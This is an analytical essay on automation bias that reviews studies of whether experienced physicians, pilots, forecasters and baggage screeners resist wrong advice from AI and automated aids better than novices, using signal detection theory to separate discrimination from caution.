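The early aviation studies used aids that announced events or gave simple directives. A modern chatbot can explain a wrong answer fluently, which might make the error harder to spot even for someone looking for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this problem in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically.

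Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional medical resources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The other half had access to error-free ones. Three physicians then scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

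| Outcome | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the second group's six cases had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those three, the whole unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in first-choice diagnoses came from the other three. The physicians with flawed advice would then have diagnosed about 62% of the flawed cases correctly, compared with 90.5% for the physicians with good advice. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so some participants may never have seen the errors, and the effect on those who did was probably larger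 still.

However, not all of this gap is harm caused by bad advice. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group working without AI. If physicians working alone would have diagnosed 75% of the cases correctly, right advice raised their accuracy by about 15 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 13. Only those 13 points would be evidence that physicians gave up good answers for bad ones. If physicians working alone would have diagnosed only 62% correctly, wrong advice did no net harm, and the whole gap comes from the improvement in the group that received right advice.

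The trial shows that qualified physicians perform much worse when the advice is wrong than when it is right, even after training in how to evaluate AI. It provides very little evidence on whether more experienced physicians are safer, because the researchers randomised the advice and had no comparison group of medical students or other beginners. Only 22 physicians were in the group with wrong advice. Splitting them evenly into junior and senior physicians would leave 11 in each half, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

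*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, tested whether warnings could help. In it, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, this group saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from three other language models. It scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

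Someone who thinks experience gives little protection could argue that these physicians already knew enough to do better and only needed a reason to use that knowledge. That is possible, but the traffic light was also a second piece of advice, so a physician who saw a red light could have rejected ChatGPT's diagnosis without looking at the case more closely. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a prompt that made physicians check the evidence but gave no hint about whether the recommendation was right.

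### How experts compare with beginners

The main weakness of this view is that most of its evidence covers only experienced people, so it shows that experts make errors but not that they make as many as novices. The engine-fire study compared two kinds of checklist among pilots, and the ChatGPT trial compared two kinds of advice among physicians. Neither design could have detected a benefit of experience, however large.

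General statements about experts often don't distinguish between being susceptible to automation bias and being as susceptible as novices. For example, van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, writes that automation bias affects highly experienced practitioners. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were affected, but they resisted wrong suggestions much better than the inexperienced ones. Sánchez describes the result more carefully, saying that experience reduced the effect without removing it.

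Some studies that do include less experienced groups find a clear advantage for experts. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes an experiment in which people made diagnoses with help from a language model. The model's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students also did the task, and resistance to bad advice rose with clinical experience.

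The comparison with medical students is more useful for judging the effect of experience than the comparison with laypeople, most of whom have no medical knowledge to check the advice against. Students have already chosen medicine, passed its entrance requirements and learned a good deal about disease, so they differ from physicians mainly in training and practice. They are also younger, however, and may use chatbots differently.

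Some physicians' accuracy held steady, while the physicians in Pakistan did much worse with wrong advice than with correct advice. The Pakistan study had no unaided group, which may explain part of this difference. If most of the gap there came from correct advice improving accuracy, the physicians could have done nearly as well with wrong advice as alone. The cases may also have differed in difficulty. A physician can reject a bad explanation much more easily for a familiar disease than for one she has rarely seen.

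Being able to judge an explanation still helps only if the operator reads it critically. In the experiment Columbia DBMI describes, participants only had to diagnose cases, and they had the advice in front of them. An operator who watches a drone for hours has to notice what the software leaves out while doing several other things. The evidence that physicians resist bad advice doesn't show that experience prevents omission errors, and the pilots' result suggests that experience could even make them more likely.

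Researchers could test this by giving novices and experts the same aid, with some wrong labels and some missing alerts, and recording whether each person looked at the relevant part of the video. If the sceptics are right, experts should skip the check about as often as novices, but do better when both have looked. If experts also look more often, experience protects them in a second way, contrary to the argument about attention. The records would also show how much of any advantage came from looking and how much from knowing what to look for.

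Some decisions don't require a comparison with novices. A hospital that relies on senior radiologists to catch the software's mistakes needs to know how many they will miss. If they miss half, they are a poor safeguard, even if junior radiologists would miss 80%. But an air force deciding whether to reserve drone supervision for former pilots needs to know how much worse novices would do with the same training and software, and it can't learn that from studies of pilots alone.

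## The view that experience makes operators more cautious

Experienced operators could accept less wrong advice than novices simply by accepting less advice of every kind, without being any better at recognising which advice is wrong. If the drone software labels 90 of 100 vehicles correctly, a novice who accepts nine labels in ten, whether they are right or wrong, accepts 81 right labels and nine wrong ones. A former pilot who accepts seven in ten, equally indiscriminately, accepts 63 right labels and seven wrong ones. She appears better protected because she catches three of the software's mistakes and he catches one, but she also rejects 27 right labels to his nine, so she identifies 66 vehicles correctly and he identifies 82.

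If this view is right, experienced people should do better than novices when the aid is wrong and worse when it is right. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a 2021 study of radiologists with roughly this result. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by incorrect advice. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues fits this view less well, because its most experienced readers did slightly better than the others even when the suggestion was right.

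### Aircrew choosing between a soldier and an AI

*Confiance et biais d’automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) compared 37 French student pilots with 37 operational fighter pilots and navigators. The task simulated close air support (attacking ground targets near friendly troops). The operational aircrew had flown such missions, while the students knew about them in theory.

In each of 64 trials, participants read a description of the target and saw two satellite images of different places that both matched the description. One image came from a soldier who guides aircraft from the ground, and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. Each source had a stated reliability of 20, 50, 70 or 90%. Participants had five seconds to click the image they thought showed the target.

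| Source with the higher stated reliability | Students who chose the AI | Operational aircrew who chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The soldier | 24% | 11% |
| Neither | 40% | 29% |
| The AI | 63% | 72% |

Marchand and colleagues had expected the older, more experienced aircrew to favour the AI when it and the soldier were equally reliable. Instead, both groups favoured the soldier, and the aircrew did so more strongly. The aircrew's preference was statistically significant, but the students' preference (p = 0.07) and the difference between the groups (p = 0.08) were not quite significant.

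The bottom row suggests that the aircrew were not cautious about automation in general. A group that generally distrusted the AI would have chosen it less often than the students did in every row, but when the AI was the more reliable source, the aircrew chose it at least as often as the students (the nine-point difference was not significant). Averaged over the top and bottom rows, the aircrew followed the more reliable source about 80% of the time and the students about 70%, a significant difference. The experienced group therefore paid more attention to the reliability figures.

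They still favoured the soldier somewhat, going against the figures in 28% of the trials where the AI was more reliable but in only 11% of those where the soldier was. The students showed a similar imbalance, so experience can't easily explain it.

The experiment also can't show how the preference affected accuracy, because neither image was the right answer. Participants chose between two advisers, a soldier and a machine, so the experiment didn't test whether they would favour their own judgement over a machine's advice. The aircrew may have learned to trust soldiers on the ground without learning to distrust machines. They were also 14 years older than the students on average, so age could explain the difference.

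### Forecasters and people who feel like experts

Forecasting offers better evidence that this caution can do harm, because researchers can compare predictions with what happened. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and that this made them less accurate. The professionals worked in national security, according to NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), a summary of a talk by Logg.

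Expertise can justify giving advice less weight, but it rarely justifies ignoring it, because even an imperfect second estimate usually improves a forecast. Suppose a forecaster and an algorithm are equally accurate, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. Averaging their estimates then halves the expected squared error. If the forecaster's expected squared error is instead half the algorithm's, the best weight for the algorithm's estimate is still one third.

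The professionals may have been discounting advice in general, not just advice from algorithms. Lay people usually gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. Logg and colleagues report that this preference weakened among people with forecasting expertise, which doesn't mean they preferred human advice. The French aircrew did prefer a human source, so the two studies may be measuring different things.

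Professional forecasters also differ from lay people in skill and in how skilled they feel. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) tried to vary only the feeling. In two experiments, 103 and 157 online workers played film executives who saw film posters and an AI's recommendations, then decided which films to produce. They first took a test, with tips that were helpful for a random half and useless for the rest. Neither set of tips helped with judging the posters. In the first experiment, people given the helpful tips rated their expertise at 5.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.6 for the others.

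The recommendations came either in words or as percentages, and for some people the format changed between the practice round and the real task. People who felt inexpert accepted more recommendations when the format changed, whereas people who felt expert hardly reacted. The evidence from the first experiment was weak, with a reported p-value of 0.07, but the same pattern appeared in the second. This suggests that feeling expert makes people less sensitive to how an aid presents its advice. It doesn't show that they follow the advice less in general. It also doesn't show that they judge the advice better, because a decision counted as "correct" if it matched majority opinion.

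In their experiment on personal finance, Wolczynski and colleagues also measured how expert people felt. The 455 participants each made eight decisions, and in each one they chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then switch. One group received advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle questions. The researchers looked at how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

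When the AI had always given advice, the 30% of participants who rated their financial skills highest accepted 38.2% of its recommendations, and everyone else accepted 73.4%. When the AI had sometimes declined to answer, the figures were 53.3% and 68.1%. The self-rated experts were less receptive in both groups, but the gap was smaller when the AI had sometimes declined to answer. A pilot study with 113 people had similar results.

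Some of the rejected advice would not have helped. Each question had two good options, and in the last two decisions the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. Someone who had picked the other good option lost nothing by keeping it. A better test is how often self-rated experts accepted advice when their first answer was poor. With an AI that always gave advice, acceptance fell from 56.7% early in the session to 41.4% later. With an AI that sometimes declined to give it, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The later rejections in the first group are clear cases of under-reliance, because the AI was right and the participants were wrong.

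These participants were not necessarily finance professionals. The effect of the AI's silences depended on how expert they rated themselves, but it had no detectable relation to the accuracy of their first answers. Self-rated experts rejected the AI's advice more often than other participants did. Because that advice was always sound, the experiment tested only half of the view that experience brings caution, and it is not known whether self-rated experts would also have rejected more bad advice.

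### Why experienced people might hold back

The trade-off that Lee and Moray found between trust and self-confidence suggests one explanation. The more confident people are in their own ability, the more they have to trust a system before they rely on it. This is reasonable when their confidence matches their skill. A pilot who identifies 95% of vehicles correctly should usually prefer her own reading to that of software that gets 90% right. If she gets only 80% right but believes she gets 95%, the same preference will make her override many correct labels.

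The finance experiment supports this explanation, since confident people rejected sound advice. Hood's second experiment supports it less. He measured self-confidence directly and found that it did not explain why people who felt inexpert accepted more recommendations after the format changed. How much people said they had relied on the AI did explain this statistically, but that nearly restates the result and doesn't show why they relied on it more.

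Wolczynski and colleagues propose a different reason, that comparing each recommendation with one's own opinion is tiring. Self-rated experts reported a lower mental burden when the AI sometimes declined to answer (2.1 on a five-point scale, against 2.6 when it always answered). Other participants reported no difference. The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the researchers estimate that the lower burden accounted for only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose among self-rated experts.

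They also cite a field study of radiologists in which two of three departments stopped using AI recommendations because they found them too demanding. This complicates the argument that experience gives little protection because everyone gets tired of checking. The same reluctance to check could make novices rely on the AI too much and experts too little, since a tired novice with no opinion of his own will probably accept the AI's recommendation, while a tired expert can keep the answer he already has.

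Experienced operators may also be more cautious because they remember more failures. Feltman, Kelley and Curry (2018), in *Army Aviators’ Perceptions of Advanced Cockpit Aircraft*, surveyed 214 US Army helicopter pilots and compared those with more than 500 flight hours to those with fewer. Of the more experienced pilots, 84.5% agreed that advanced cockpit systems can get you into trouble as easily as out of it, compared with 77% of the less experienced pilots. The more experienced group was also more likely to agree that some pilots will misuse such systems to stretch the boundaries of safety (45.5% against 33.7%).

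This is weak evidence that experience leads to distrust. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the first difference is about six percentage points, so a gap of seven or eight points could easily be due to chance. Only four of the experienced pilots thought that advanced cockpits would make flying less safe. Feltman and colleagues suggest that experienced pilots may have seen the dangers of automation for themselves, but they also note that those pilots tend to be older, and they report no data on past failures.

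Attitudes are also an uncertain guide to behaviour, so a pilot who says she distrusts cockpit automation may follow it as often as other pilots do. In another of Hood's experiments, business analysts and editors from a US intelligence agency counted errors in a text with help from an AI. Those who saw only the one answer the AI selected said they relied on the AI more than those who saw the output of six algorithms and had to pick the best. But the two groups' answers were about equally close to the AI's.

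Interviews with pilots of unmanned aircraft suggest that experience can also build trust. *Avoiding automation surprise*, by Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, reports interviews with nine pilots, who each described one occasion when they had intervened in automated flight and another when the system had called for intervention. When the pilots talked about trusting the system, they mentioned their past experience with it more than anything else. One said that thinking through what had happened in an incident, and why, had repaired their trust. When the pilots talked about distrust, they most often mentioned not knowing enough about how the automation worked or what the aircraft was doing. A failure that operators come to understand may therefore damage their trust less than a harmless event they can't explain.

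A count of interventions is also a poor measure of distrust, because these pilots intervened for many reasons. Three took over to avoid bad weather, two to correct an input error, and one to avoid other air traffic. Only three were dealing with a fault that the system had not yet reported, which shows that experienced operators can avoid some omission errors. But the researchers asked only about interventions, and excluded any that ended badly, such as in a crash. The interviews therefore can't show how often experienced pilots miss a fault or intervene for no good reason.

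Personal accountability could also make people more cautious. Grindley and colleagues note that many countries require a human to command an unmanned aircraft and take legal responsibility for it. An operational pilot has had that kind of responsibility, while a student or a paid volunteer usually hasn't. Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable checked automation more and made fewer errors, though people who check advice more carefully may still accept just as much of it.

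Accountability could even make operators less cautious. A pilot who expects an inquiry after any mistaken strike has a reason to reject doubtful labels, but if she expects her superiors to ask why she ignored the computer, she has a reason to accept them. So we should expect accountability to produce caution only where organisations blame people more for following bad advice than for rejecting good advice. Researchers could test this fairly easily by telling operators in advance which of the two errors they will have to explain.

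Doubts about automation also matter less when operators have no other way to do the job. Some of the pilots whom Grindley and colleagues interviewed said they had to keep using the automation when something went wrong, because they couldn't fly the aircraft by hand. An observer might think such a pilot trusts the automation when she just has no alternative. An image analyst nearly always has one, since she can look at the video herself, unless she is a novice who can't interpret it.

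Experienced operators may overestimate how well they can work without automation. In the Army survey, 35% of the more experienced pilots disagreed that flying advanced cockpit aircraft would make their basic flying skills deteriorate, compared with 24% of the others. Feltman and colleagues worry that this is overconfidence, because earlier research suggests that manual skills decay when pilots mostly fly automated aircraft. A pilot who switches off a good autopilot and then flies badly by hand makes things worse, even if her doubts were reasonable.

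### When caution is worth its cost

Experienced operators may also be more cautious because they consider a wrong action more serious. Someone who has seen the results of a mistaken strike may think it far worse than letting a real target go. If so, she should reject some labels that are probably right, and we can calculate how much doubt is enough to justify rejecting one.

Let p be the chance that the label is wrong, given everything the operator has seen so far. Let A be the cost of accepting a wrong label and B the cost of a needless override, which means rejecting a right one. If she accepts the label, her expected cost is pA. If she overrides it, her expected cost is (1 − p)B. She should therefore override when pA is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

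p > B / (A + B)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and she should override only when the label is more likely wrong than right. If accepting a wrong label is nine times as bad as a needless override, the threshold falls to 10%.

Suppose she sees 100 labels, each with a 15% chance of being wrong. Suppose also that a needless override does one unit of harm and accepting a wrong label does nine. Accepting all 100 labels would do 135 units of harm on average (15 × 9), while overriding them all would do 85. Overriding them all is therefore the better choice, even though her accuracy would be low because she would reject about 85 right labels to stop about 15 wrong ones.

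Slight evidence may be enough to push her over the threshold. If 6% of the software's labels are wrong, she should accept a label when she knows nothing else about it. But the chance of error rises above 10% if she notices something that is about 1.75 times as likely to appear with a wrong label as with a right one. An oddly shaped shadow might be enough. An operator who overrides the software on such evidence could be acting rationally, even though most of the labels she rejects are right.

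Each correct label she rejects still counts as under-reliance, but even a sensible policy produces some under-reliance. She makes a mistake when she overrides labels whose chance of being wrong is below the threshold. If only 5% of the 100 labels were wrong, accepting them all would result in a loss of 45 units, and overriding them all would result in a loss of 95. A single memorable failure could lead her to this mistake by making her believe that the error rate was 15% rather than 5%. If nobody tells her which overrides were needless, she has no reason to change her mind.

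She could also be weighing the two errors wrongly. Suppose her commander thinks a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, but she fears for her career and acts as if it were 19 times as bad. Her threshold for overriding a label is then a 5% chance of error instead of 10%, so between those two figures she will override labels that her commander would want her to accept.

The harm mistakes can do doesn't explain all the caution in the studies. In the French experiment, bombing the wrong place would be equally bad whether the soldier or the AI had suggested it, so that harm is no reason to prefer the soldier when both are equally reliable. The aircrew may have doubted the AI's stated reliability, or expected less blame for trusting a soldier. Harm is also a poor justification for the forecasters' caution if the aim was only to be accurate, since an error is then equally bad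 whether it comes from the advice or from the forecaster.

The same reasoning calls for less caution with some aids. If a warning tells a pilot to pull up to avoid hitting the ground, obeying a false alarm wastes a little time and fuel, while ignoring a real one could kill her. Even if ignoring a real alarm were only nine times as bad as obeying a false one, the threshold would be 90%, so she should override the warning only if the chance that it is false is higher than that. If experienced operators are cautious because they understand the consequences of each error, they should readily override an aid that recommends strikes and rarely override one that warns of a collision. If they simply distrust automation, they should override both more often than novices do. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving the same pilots and novices both kinds of aid.

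The formula also assumes that the operator can only accept or override, when she can often check. A check that would settle the question is worth making if it costs less than the expected cost of either accepting or overriding. With the nine-to-one costs, checking is most valuable when the chance of error is 10%, because accepting and overriding then have the same expected cost, 0.9 units. A check is then worth making if it costs less than 0.9 units, but if the chance of error is only 2%, it has to cost less than 0.18.

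Losing a real target is much worse than taking the time to replay two seconds of video, so an analyst who has that time should seldom override a label on suspicion alone. The replay wouldn't help a novice who can't tell a civilian cab from a military one, and overriding doubtful labels may be the best he can do.

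## Whether following the aid less often means judging it better

The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but they also changed their answers less often in general. They may have been better judges of advice or just more cautious. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide whether a faint signal is present, can separate the two explanations by combining the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice.

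### How signal detection theory works

The theory began in research on the senses. *Beyond detection rate* explains that an observer has to decide whether a signal is present or there is only background noise. Signals usually produce more evidence than noise, but the two overlap, so she must choose a cut-off and will make some mistakes wherever she puts it. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. To make fewer of both, she needs to be better at telling signals from noise.

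*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check the output of AI systems. In the drone example, the operator looks at a truck and its label, and overrides the label if her doubt about it exceeds her threshold. Wrong labels raise more doubt on average than right ones, but a right label can look odd in bad light and a wrong one can look convincing.

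Suppose her doubt follows one bell curve for right labels and another, equally wide but further up the scale, for wrong ones. Her discrimination is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. We can't observe her doubt, but we can work out this distance from her decisions. If she accepts 84% of right labels, her threshold is one standard deviation above the centre of the curve for right labels, because 84% of a bell curve lies below that point. If she also accepts 16% of wrong labels, the same threshold is one standard deviation below the centre of the other curve, so the centres are two standard deviations apart.

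The function z does this conversion for any percentage, so z(84%) is about 1, z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. The usual symbol for discrimination is d′:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The position of the threshold drops out of the subtraction, so an operator who becomes more cautious without getting better at judging labels keeps the same d′. A second measure, c, shows how cautious she is:

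c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

A positive c means she tends to reject advice, and a negative c means she tends to accept it. Both formulas require the curves to be equally wide. If they aren't, a change in caution alone can look like a small change in discrimination.

### Three operators with the same aid

Suppose an aid labels 100 vehicles as civilian or military and gets 90 right. Each vehicle must be one or the other, so rejecting a wrong label gives the right answer and rejecting a right label gives the wrong one. A novice accepts 95% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones. His d′ is 1.64 − 0.25, or 1.39.

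A second operator judges labels no better than the novice, but she is more cautious and accepts only 30% of the wrong ones. Her d′ is also 1.39 and z(30%) is −0.52, so z for the right labels is 0.87, and she accepts about 81% of them. A third operator also accepts 30% of the wrong labels but still 95% of the right ones, so her d′ is 2.17.

| Operator | Right labels rejected (of 90) | Wrong labels accepted (of 10) | d′ | c | Total errors |
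|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 4.5 | 6 | 1.39 | −0.95 | 10.5 |
| Cautious operator | about 17 | 3 | 1.39 | −0.17 | about 20 |
| Better judge | 4.5 | 3 | 2.17 | −0.56 | 7.5 |

If an experiment scored operators only on the cases the aid labeled wrongly, the cautious operator and the better judge would appear equally well protected, although the cautious operator makes nearly three times as many errors overall. Counting agreement would be even more misleading. The cautious operator agrees with the aid about 76 times, compared with 88.5 for the better judge and 91.5 for the novice, and so would seem least dependent on it despite making the most errors.

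The novice would do slightly better if he stopped checking and accepted every label, which would produce only ten errors. At the best threshold for his level of discrimination, he would accept about 99% of the right labels and 81% of the wrong ones, making about nine errors. The better judge could also improve by becoming less cautious. Because wrong labels are rare, only strong doubt justifies an override, so at her best threshold she would accept nearly half of the wrong labels and make about six errors. Accepting wrong advice less often is therefore not always an improvement, even for someone who judges advice well.

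Weighting the two kinds of error differently can reverse the ranking of the first two operators. If accepting a wrong label does nine times as much harm as a needless override, as in the earlier override example, the novice does 58.5 units of harm and the cautious operator about 44. The better judge still does the least harm, at 31.5 units.

These figures would be hard to measure for real operators. With only ten wrong labels, each one moves the acceptance rate by ten percentage points. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the difference in d′ between the novice and the better judge would be about 0.7, nearly as large as the difference. Researchers therefore need many participants or many wrong labels. They could get more wrong labels by making the aid less reliable, but people should trust such an aid less, and the results might not apply to a more reliable one.

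### Agreement that the advice did not cause

An analyst who identifies 95% of vehicles correctly and never looks at the aid's labels will still agree with most of them. If her accuracy is the same whether the aid is right or wrong, she will appear to accept 95% of the right labels and 5% of the wrong ones. This gives her a d′ of about 3.3, even though the aid didn't influence her. An organisation that cares only about her final answers may not mind. But her d′ measures how well she identifies vehicles, not how she would respond if she saw a label that contradicted her.

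*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance only for cases where a person's own answer differs from the aid's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach with ten datasets. These contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and detecting fake videos.

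People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. When they did, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people mostly kept their own answers and were only a little more willing to change them when the AI was right. For some datasets, Berger and colleagues had to estimate these rates by comparing people who had advice with others who didn't, because nobody had recorded people's first answers.

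In five of the datasets, the same people worked with and without AI, so Berger and colleagues could rank them by their unaided accuracy. They found no systematic differences between high and low performers in how they used advice. This is evidence against the idea that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to defer to advice. It is only indirect evidence about experience, because the ranking compared people within each dataset, such as dermatologists with other dermatologists, and measured accuracy rather than years of practice.

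High and low performers should treat advice differently. Suppose that an AI gets 80% of two-way choices right and that its errors are unrelated to the person's. When the two disagree, the AI is right in 31% of cases if the person is right 90% of the time, and in 73% of cases if the person is right 60% of the time. With no other clues, the more accurate person should keep her answer and the other should switch. A skilled operator who rejects more conflicting advice than a novice may therefore be responding sensibly to her own skill, even if she can't tell which advice is wrong.

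The effect of a poorly placed threshold depends on the task. Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but chooses the best occasions to do so. They attribute any shortfall against this benchmark to poor discrimination between those occasions and others, and the rest of the loss to following the AI too much or too little. In an experiment with multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, participants followed the AI more often than was ideal. But nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so general caution would have helped them very little.

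An aid can also change people's thresholds without changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 members of the public judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. They needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present than people who worked without AI, but their overall accuracy was about the same. A different design, which helped people explore the evidence but recommended no answer, had no detectable effect on the threshold.

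People who knew more about the task had better discrimination, but their thresholds were no different. All the participants were lay people, so Benk and Miller go too far in concluding that experts are just as susceptible to the shift. Knowledge could also affect how far a recommendation moves people's thresholds even if it is unrelated to their average threshold.

### Airport screeners and students

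In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019), Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues gave the same aid to people with and without task experience. They recruited 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students who had never screened baggage, and excluded one student for very poor performance. The screeners had worked in the job for 16.5 months on average and three years at most.

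Participants looked at 265 X-ray images of bags, about half of which contained a gun or a knife. For each image, they had 20 seconds either to click "OK" or to mark a suspicious item and click "Not OK". A random half of each group had an automated aid, so there were 15 people in each of the four conditions. Those with the aid could switch at any time between three settings: no help, a red frame around the whole bag if the aid detected a weapon, or a red frame around the suspected item. Both frame settings displayed "No target" if the aid detected nothing.

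The aid worked correctly on 75% of images and never missed a weapon. On the rest, it either raised a false alarm on a harmless bag or framed a harmless item in a bag that had a weapon elsewhere. Participants knew only that the aid might sometimes fail.

Here d′ measures how well people distinguished bags with weapons from harmless ones, not how well they judged the advice. A positive c means they leaned towards answering "OK". Compliance is agreement with the alarms, and reliance is agreement with the "No target" messages. These figures come from the article's main table of results, which conflicts with some averages in its text.

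| | Screeners without aid | Screeners with aid | Students without aid | Students with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| c | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Weapons correctly located | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
| Compliance | – | 76% | – | 58% |
| Reliance | – | 96% | – | 88% |

The aid improved the students' detection but made almost no difference to the screeners'. The difference between the two gains just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The evidence that students gained more was stronger for locating the weapon (p = 0.009). Even with the aid, the students did much worse than screeners without it.

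Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected the students to follow the aid more, but the screeners agreed with it more often, both when it raised an alarm and when it didn't. The researchers suggest that the screeners were better at estimating the aid's reliability, since their 76% compliance was close to the 75% reliability reported for alarms. But someone who accepted 76% of alarms at random would match it equally closely, so the match doesn't show good judgement.

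A simpler explanation for the gap is that screeners are better at finding weapons. Most alarms came with a real weapon, so screeners would often have agreed with the alarms even if they had ignored them.

The scores of participants who worked without the aid allow a rough test of this explanation, though Chavaillaz and colleagues did not carry it out. These participants' average d′ and c imply that unaided screeners answered "Not OK" for about 76% of bags with weapons and 6% of harmless bags, while unaided students did so for about 48% and 11%.

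We also need to know how many alarms came with a weapon. If the two kinds of failure were equally common, 200 images would include 100 bags with weapons, all of which set off an alarm, and 25 false alarms on harmless bags. A weapon would then be present for 100 of 125 alarms, or 80%. People who ignored the aid would have agreed with this share of its alarms:

Screeners: (0.8 × 76%) + (0.2 × 6%) ≈ 62%

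Students: (0.8 × 48%) + (0.2 × 11%) ≈ 41%

Skill alone would therefore produce a gap of about 21 percentage points, and the actual gap was 18. Using the article's figure of 75% instead of 80% gives 59% and 39%, which leads to the same conclusion. The "No target" messages show a similar pattern. Screeners who ignored them would have agreed with them about 94% of the time, and students about 89%. The actual figures were 96% and 88%.

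The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the screeners followed the aid more. Alarms seem to have raised agreement by about 14 points among screeners and 17 among students, a difference too small to interpret. The estimate has weaknesses because it uses group averages and assumes that the bags that set off false alarms were no more confusing than other harmless bags. The compliance and reliance figures also cover only 12 of the 15 screeners with the aid, since the other three never turned it on.

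These results also don't fit the idea that confidence makes experienced people follow the aid less often. With the aid, screeners rated their confidence at 7.2 out of 10 and students at 4.3, yet alarms seem to have influenced both groups about equally.

### What the screeners did with false alarms

Compliance includes responses to both correct and false alarms, so it can't show whether experience protected the screeners from bad advice. The published averages allow an even rougher estimate of that protection. With the aid, screeners answered "Not OK" for about 9% of harmless bags and students for about 15%. If a quarter of harmless bags set off a false alarm, the other three-quarters had a "No target" message, which screeners contradicted about 4% of the time and students about 12%. To reach the overall figures, both groups must then have accepted about a quarter of the false alarms.

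Without the aid, screeners called only about 6% of harmless bags suspicious, and students about 11%. If the estimate is right, false alarms misled both groups, and the screeners' experience gave them no clear protection. The screeners did better at accepting correct alarms, answering "Not OK" for about 84% of bags with weapons, compared with 67% for students. So they were probably better at telling correct alarms from false ones, but a study that measured only responses to wrong advice would have found no difference between the groups.

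The estimate is fragile because the calculation multiplies any error in the averages for harmless bags several times. The 9% figure also includes the three screeners who never used the aid. Chavaillaz and colleagues could settle the question by counting each group's responses to the false alarms directly.

The students' lower agreement with the aid was not a sign of good judgement. Someone who copied the aid would have answered "OK" or "Not OK" correctly for about 87% of bags, since the answer is still right when the aid frames the wrong item in a bag with a weapon. Students with the aid got only about 76% right. They would have done much better by following it more, but they couldn't have known this because nobody had told them that it never missed a weapon. Screeners with the aid got about 87% right, so on this measure they did no better than someone who copied it.

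Copying the aid would be a bad idea at a real checkpoint, where weapons are rare. If one bag in 1,000 contained a weapon and the aid raised false alarms on a quarter of harmless bags, there would be about 250 false alarms for every weapon. How readily people accepted alarms in the experiment is therefore a poor guide to how readily they would, or should, accept them at work.

The aid also made both groups more willing to report a weapon, by a similar amount. As c fell, they found more weapons but also stopped more harmless bags. This resembles the shift Benk and Miller found, and some shift is reasonable. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) calculates different ideal thresholds after an alarm and after no alarm, because an alarm makes a weapon more likely. A single value of c for people who use an aid averages these two thresholds, so it can't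 show whether they adjusted correctly to each message.

Other factors also limit what the experiment can show about experience. The screeners averaged about 46 years old and the students about 26. The screeners had also passed a selection process and regular tests. Even the most experienced screeners had only three years in the job, so the results may not apply to people with decades of practice.

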